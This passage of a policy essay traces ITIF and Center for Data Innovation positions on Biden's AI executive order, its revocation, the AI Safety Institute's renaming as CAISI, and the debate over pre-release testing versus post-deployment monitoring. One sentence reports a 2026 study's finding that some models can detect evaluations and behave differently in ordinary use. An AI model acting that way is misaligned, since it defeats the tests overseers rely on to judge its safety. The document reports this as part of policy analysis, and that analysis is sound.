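The NIST example supports repeated testing better than it supports testing in real use. NIST evaluated products already on the market, but a laboratory could have run the same test on an algorithm before anyone bought it. Omaar acknowledged that these evaluations remained technical. She wanted the institutes to go further by tracking failures as they occurred and using them to decide what to test. She also wanted them to study how much energy models use and how they affect public trust and behavior.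 For example, she noted that two people may read the same accurate summary of health information differently, and one may come away misinformed.

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) also argued the same month, in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, that governments should combine information on how people use models with records of incidents and their effects.

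Tracking incidents reveals a problem only after something has gone wrong. That is acceptable when a chatbot gives a confusing summary and its developer can correct the fault, but it is a poor way to learn that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes how the American and British safety institutes were testing for such dangers in advance. Their tests covered the model's biological capabilities and the strength of its safeguards. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* (2024) found "significant shortcomings" in the results for both.

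Open-weight models make the difficulty worse. If an evaluation reveals a serious fault in a closed model, the developer can change the model or withdraw it. Nobody can do that with weights people have already downloaded, and there may be no operator who can see how they use them. The Center opposed restrictions on releasing open models and also wanted the safety institutes to shift their attention to what happens after release. Together, these positions leave little protection against a severe danger in an open model. Omaar's category of predictable risks would justify testing for such a danger before release, but she did not draw that conclusion in her October commentary.

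She also took two positions that October that are hard to combine. In the commentary, she warned that better metrics for predicting harmful models would not be enough to shape effective regulation. In her filing on the reporting rule, she wanted BIS to rely on measures of performance. These positions are compatible if performance decides only who must report, but a performance threshold still depends on the kind of pre-release testing she wanted the institutes to move away from.

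The government later took up Omaar's subject but did not accept the shift. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and its staff held three workshops that spring on monitoring AI systems in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on those workshops and 87 papers in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They agreed with Omaar that controlled tests cannot reproduce real conditions. They also raised a problem she had not, that some models can detect an evaluation and may therefore behave differently in ordinary use.

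Rao and colleagues called testing before release valuable and described monitoring as a complement to it. They reported that practitioners had repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring, but found that the methods were still immature. Omaar had wanted the safety institutes to lead this work. In March 2026, Rao and colleagues still listed who should do the monitoring as an unsettled question.

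## The revocation and the case for an adoption agenda

The Center filed its comments on the reporting rule in October 2024, a few weeks before the presidential election. Republicans had promised in their platform to repeal EO 14110, claiming it "hinders AI Innovation". After Trump won, ITIF's staff wrote less about the order's details and more about what should replace it.

### Advice to the president-elect

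That November, Castro told the Wall Street Journal that repeal could cut red tape and speed up product launches, but could also leave businesses to investigate the safety of AI models themselves, according to ITIF's summary.

Repealing the order could remove little red tape for most companies, since BIS expected its reporting rule to cover at most 15 of them. Axios' *What's next for the AI executive order* (2024) said in December that the order largely did not aim to regulate the private sector and that repeal might be "more of a rebrand".

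Castro's warning about safety checks also needs qualifying, because Section 4.2 did not tell officials to share developers' test results with customers. Businesses could use the guidelines and evaluations that NIST and the AI Safety Institute published, so the effect of repeal depended on whether that work continued. At least some of it did. According to NIST, the institute's successor, CAISI, evaluated the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 in 2026.

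A week after the election, Omaar's *For Trump, Delivering for Voters Means Delivering on AI* recommended an agenda of adoption, innovation and diffusion. She used "diffusion" to mean spreading AI's benefits beyond the coastal technology centers. Omaar wrote that Biden's order had "focused primarily on mitigating risks", citing the oversight boards and governance guidelines it required of agencies.

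Omaar argued that Trump would need to do more than repeal the order and remove regulatory barriers to secure the American lead over China. She wanted deployment plans for each sector, incentives for companies to invest in AI, and a coordinated policy on data. She also warned Trump not to dismantle the CHIPS and Science Act, a law from Biden's term that subsidizes domestic chip manufacturing.

On 26 November the Center for Data Innovation published Omaar's advice on a possible White House "AI czar". She wanted this official to hold agencies accountable for adopting AI, push back against state rules such as California's AI laws, and resist "overreaching enforcement actions" by bodies such as the Justice Department. She gave no example of such an action.

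### Reactions to the repeal

In a statement on 13 January, during Biden's last week in office, Castro criticized another of the president's AI policies, new export controls known as the AI diffusion rule (ITIF, 2025). He thought that pressing other countries to choose between the United States and China would alienate partners and could strengthen China.

ITIF appears to have published no statement on the revocation of EO 14110, or on EO 14179, between 20 and 31 January 2025. On 22 January, ITIF (2025) published Castro's response to Stargate, a private venture that planned to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure. He praised the "shared commitment" of the administration and technology leaders but did not mention the repeal two days earlier. ITIF's view of the repeal therefore has to be inferred from earlier and later documents, chiefly Castro's mixed forecast in November and Omaar's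 filing in March.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, welcomed the change within days. It wrote that Trump had "rightly hit the reset button" and called Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based". It objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act and wanted OMB to return to a 2020 Trump administration memorandum that told agencies to avoid actions that needlessly hampered AI.

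R Street also accused Biden's OMB of encouraging agency heads to "micromanage AI developments". That is a poor description of M-24-10 and M-24-18, which covered the government's own use and purchase of AI. R Street and ITIF both wanted fewer barriers for companies, but R Street praised Trump for constraining the administrative state, while Omaar wanted agencies to do more to promote AI.

Americans for Prosperity's *AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) criticized Biden's order even more harshly, calling it a threat to American competitiveness and accusing him of abusing emergency powers. Omaar had supported collecting data from developers under those powers, and she did not attack their use in her March filing.

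Opponents of the repeal sometimes overstated what the order had done. Alondra Nelson of the Center for American Progress condemned the repeal as dangerous (*CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*). Nicole Gill of the nonprofit Accountable Tech listed protections against fraud, discrimination and unsafe medical tools, and said that with the order gone "these protections disappear". But the statutes behind the order's guidance on housing and employment remained in force, and the revocation did not undo agencies' finished work.

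Some executives were ambivalent about Biden's order. Alexandr Wang, head of the AI company Scale, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it "had a lot in it." He strongly agreed with some of it but declined to say which part was harmful.

### Castro's forecasts about the AI Safety Institute and bias

In Roll Call's *Trump reboots AI policy* in February 2025, Castro predicted that the administration would probably keep the AI Safety Institute, perhaps under a new name. He also expected "more concrete definitions of harm" and less federal attention to bias, as officials moved away from the Biden administration's concern with diversity, equity and inclusion.

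Castro was right about the institute, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed CAISI on 3 June 2025 but kept within NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) said CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which matches Castro's expectation of more concrete harms. Lutnick said the old standards would no longer limit innovators, although the institute's guidelines had been voluntary.

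Castro's forecast about bias was right about discrimination. Biden had listed "assessing and mitigating disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination" among the minimum practices for agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) replaced M-24-10 in April and has no separate requirement to do this. It still directs agencies to consider civil rights and unlawful discrimination when they assess a system's likely effects.

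Political bias, however, received more federal attention. In *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". CSIS's *Trump's Moves to Modernize U.S. Technology Policy* identified this as a possible exception to the administration's retreat from examining companies' models. In his published remarks, Castro had predicted the retreat but not this exception.

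### The March 2025 filing

EO 14179 required an AI action plan, and the White House asked the public for suggestions. Omaar (2025) replied for the Center on 14 March with seven priorities:

- speed up AI adoption through plans for each sector and a fully funded National AI Initiative Office
- use AI to improve systems such as health care, disaster response and supply chains
- reorient export policy toward winning markets for American AI, with targeted restrictions on adversaries
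- create a National Data Foundation to pay for high-quality datasets
- write standard contract terms for agencies that buy AI
- preserve the AI Safety Institute but refocus it on evaluation after release
- build AI partnerships with African countries and support open-source models

Adoption was to be the "cornerstone" of the plan. Omaar wanted officials to copy a British method of scanning for promising uses of AI, running pilots and expanding the ones that worked. She also pointed to China's "lights-out" factories, which run around the clock without human workers, and proposed a national challenge to bring AI-powered robots into American manufacturing.

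Omaar's second priority, which she called "structural transformation", depends on the difference between making a discovery and delivering it. AI might help researchers find a drug, for example, but patients also need a health system that can get it to them. She argued that companies have a clear commercial reason to invest in discoveries but less reason to repair the systems that deliver them, so government should support those repairs.

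She illustrated this with the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who went to a nursing home after breaking his leg and ankle. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, used an AI model to decide how long to cover his care, and allegedly stopped paying too soon. Omaar thought such systems should be fixed rather than abandoned. She recommended research into tools like INVASE, which uses one neural network to pick out the patient details that may have driven a decision and another to check how well those details account for the model's output.

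The example also shows why adoption and risk control are hard to separate. Biden required federal agencies to monitor their own AI and provide human review of adverse decisions, which could help catch this kind of error. Those requirements did not apply to private insurers, but a federal agency that adopted a similar model would need safeguards like these.

She wrote that existing export controls did little to slow China and reduced American companies' sales. But she also wanted BIS to extend them to chip components and to any technology using American intellectual property, wherever it was made. She reasoned that gaps let Chinese companies get around the controls, but stricter rules could reduce American companies' sales further.

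Britain planned a library to make public data easier to find. The foundation Omaar proposed would also pay to create new datasets, including in the private sector. She also proposed standard contract terms to help new vendors and keep agencies from borrowing European clauses that demand error-free training data, a requirement she considered often impractical.

Omaar defended the AI Safety Institute partly by arguing that without federal standards, states would keep writing their own rules and companies would face conflicting requirements. She wanted the institute to supply evidence of how AI performs in use, along with national databases of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The incident database would be modeled on the systems federal agencies use for medical devices and aviation accidents.

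This might not have restrained the states. The institute could not make law, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 after the institute had started work. Omaar answered that the institute had spent too much effort on pre-release tests and so gave regulators too little to work with. Better evidence might improve state laws, but it could also give legislators more reasons to pass them.

Just Security compared the submissions and found that Anthropic also wanted to keep the institute and that two other think tanks also proposed incident and vulnerability databases. Most submissions complained of slow adoption in government. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) disagreed, warning that rushing adoption could waste public money on "snake oil" products.

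Omaar got part of what she wanted from the institute. Lutnick's June 2025 list of CAISI's tasks focused on security testing and foreign AI, and did not include an incident database. In 2026, CAISI agreed to work with the General Services Administration, and NIST said the work would include tools for agencies to measure how AI systems perform after deployment.

### Was Biden's order mostly about risk?

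In the filing, Omaar wrote that Biden's order had told agencies to integrate AI but was "overwhelmingly focused on risk mitigation". She had used a very similar sentence in her November commentary, with "primarily" instead of "overwhelmingly". She gave no new evidence for the stronger word, and in October 2023 she had called the order's focus on adoption "encouraging".

Her evidence was the order's demand for oversight boards, governance guidelines and guardrails. The requirement for boards is in a list of instructions to OMB in section 10 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The same list required major agencies to develop AI strategies and "pursue high-impact AI use cases". Elsewhere in the section, Biden told agencies to give staff access to secure generative AI, at least for experiments and low-risk routine tasks, and the General Services Administration to make AI services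 easier to buy.

Section 5 covered some of what Omaar later called structural transformation and diffusion. The Energy Department had 180 days to report on how AI could improve electric grid planning and operation, and to develop tools for building models that could streamline permitting. The National Science Foundation had 150 days to fund at least one regional innovation program that prioritized AI. The Commerce Department was to help startups get equipment and data through its semiconductor programs.

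Omaar's charge is stronger when judged by the force of the provisions rather than their number. Under Biden's OMB guidance, agencies had to meet the minimum risk practices by 1 December 2024. Biden set no comparable penalty for agencies that adopted too little AI, and he often asked officials only to "consider" measures to promote it. It is defensible to describe his instructions on government use with the word "primarily", but not "overwhelmingly".

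When Trump revoked the order, Givens of CDT gave a different account, telling MeriTalk that agencies had spent significant time on guidance "to support AI adoption while respecting people's rights and safety". New America, another think tank, argued in its comments on the action plan that people must trust AI before they will adopt it, and that trust depends on safe and fair systems. On that view, a rule about risk can also promote adoption. Omaar treated reducing risk and promoting adoption more as competing priorities, although she too wanted better evaluation.

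Agencies reported much more AI use while the order was in force. MeriTalk put the number of federal uses at more than 1,700 by the end of 2024, up from 757 a year earlier. The increase makes it hard to argue that the order stopped agencies from adopting AI, but it does not show that the order caused the growth. Generative AI was spreading quickly anyway, and a small pilot counts the same as a system that serves millions of people.

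Trump's officials shared Omaar's complaint. When the White House (2025) announced its new OMB memoranda that April, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for a "widening gap" in adoption. He was promoting a replacement for Biden's policy and gave no figures. The gap could also have widened while agencies used more AI each year, if private companies increased their use faster.

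But the new memoranda kept the bodies Omaar had cited as signs of an excessive focus on risk. In M-25-21, OMB told each major agency to convene an AI governance board chaired by its deputy secretary or an equivalent official. It also kept the Chief AI Officers and their council, the yearly lists of AI uses, and minimum practices for systems with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had to stop using any such system if they could not meet those practices.

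Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) called the continuity between the two administrations' memoranda "more striking than the change". But the new rules gave agencies more room to act. OMB exempted small, temporary pilots from the minimum practices under certain conditions, and told agencies to let officials at the lowest appropriate level accept risks. It also gave major agencies 180 days to write public strategies for removing barriers to AI.

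The companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, nearly met one of Omaar's seven requests. According to Brookings, it gave the General Services Administration 200 days to build an online collection of purchasing tools, including sample contract language.

The Trump administration was committed to faster adoption, yet it decided that it needed the governance boards too and kept them. That weakens Omaar's use of the boards as evidence, though it does not contradict her recommendations, because she had not asked Trump to abolish them.

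### ITIF on Trump's later AI policies

The White House published its AI action plan in July 2025. In *President Trump's AI Action Plan Meets the Moment*, Omaar said the plan showed that the administration was "serious about winning the global AI race". She praised its measures on infrastructure, regulation and exports, and its plans for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under relaxed rules. Her main reservation was that Americans would need to see practical gains, such as lower energy bills and better health care, before they supported the effort.

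Trump signed three AI orders that month, on data centers, exports and the objectivity of AI models the government buys. Omaar welcomed all three in *President Trump's AI Executive Orders Will Advance US Goals*. She said the order on objectivity would use "the power of the purse" to encourage accurate and objective models. She did not discuss who would judge objectivity or what it would cost developers to prove it. CSIS had already warned that the administration would need to keep talking to industry to keep its policy on ideological bias from holding companies back.

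The administration took a harder line on state laws than Omaar had proposed in March. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended withholding federal AI funds from states with "burdensome" AI regulations, but said states should remain free to pass "prudent laws". The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), which Trump issued on 11 December, sought a national policy framework for AI. Omaar had asked for federal resistance to state AI laws a year earlier, so the Center shared the general aim, but her earlier statements do not show what ITIF thought of the order's methods.

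Trump signed another order, on AI and cybersecurity, in June 2026. Maldonado, the Center's associate director of AI policy, responded for the Center in *New Executive Order Takes Constructive Approach to AI Cybersecurity Risks*. She approved of the plans to expand AI-enabled security tools and work with leading developers, and urged officials to strengthen the defenses of government and critical infrastructure. She also praised Trump for "explicitly rejecting mandatory licensing requirements", which Biden had not imposed on AI developers in EO 14110 either.
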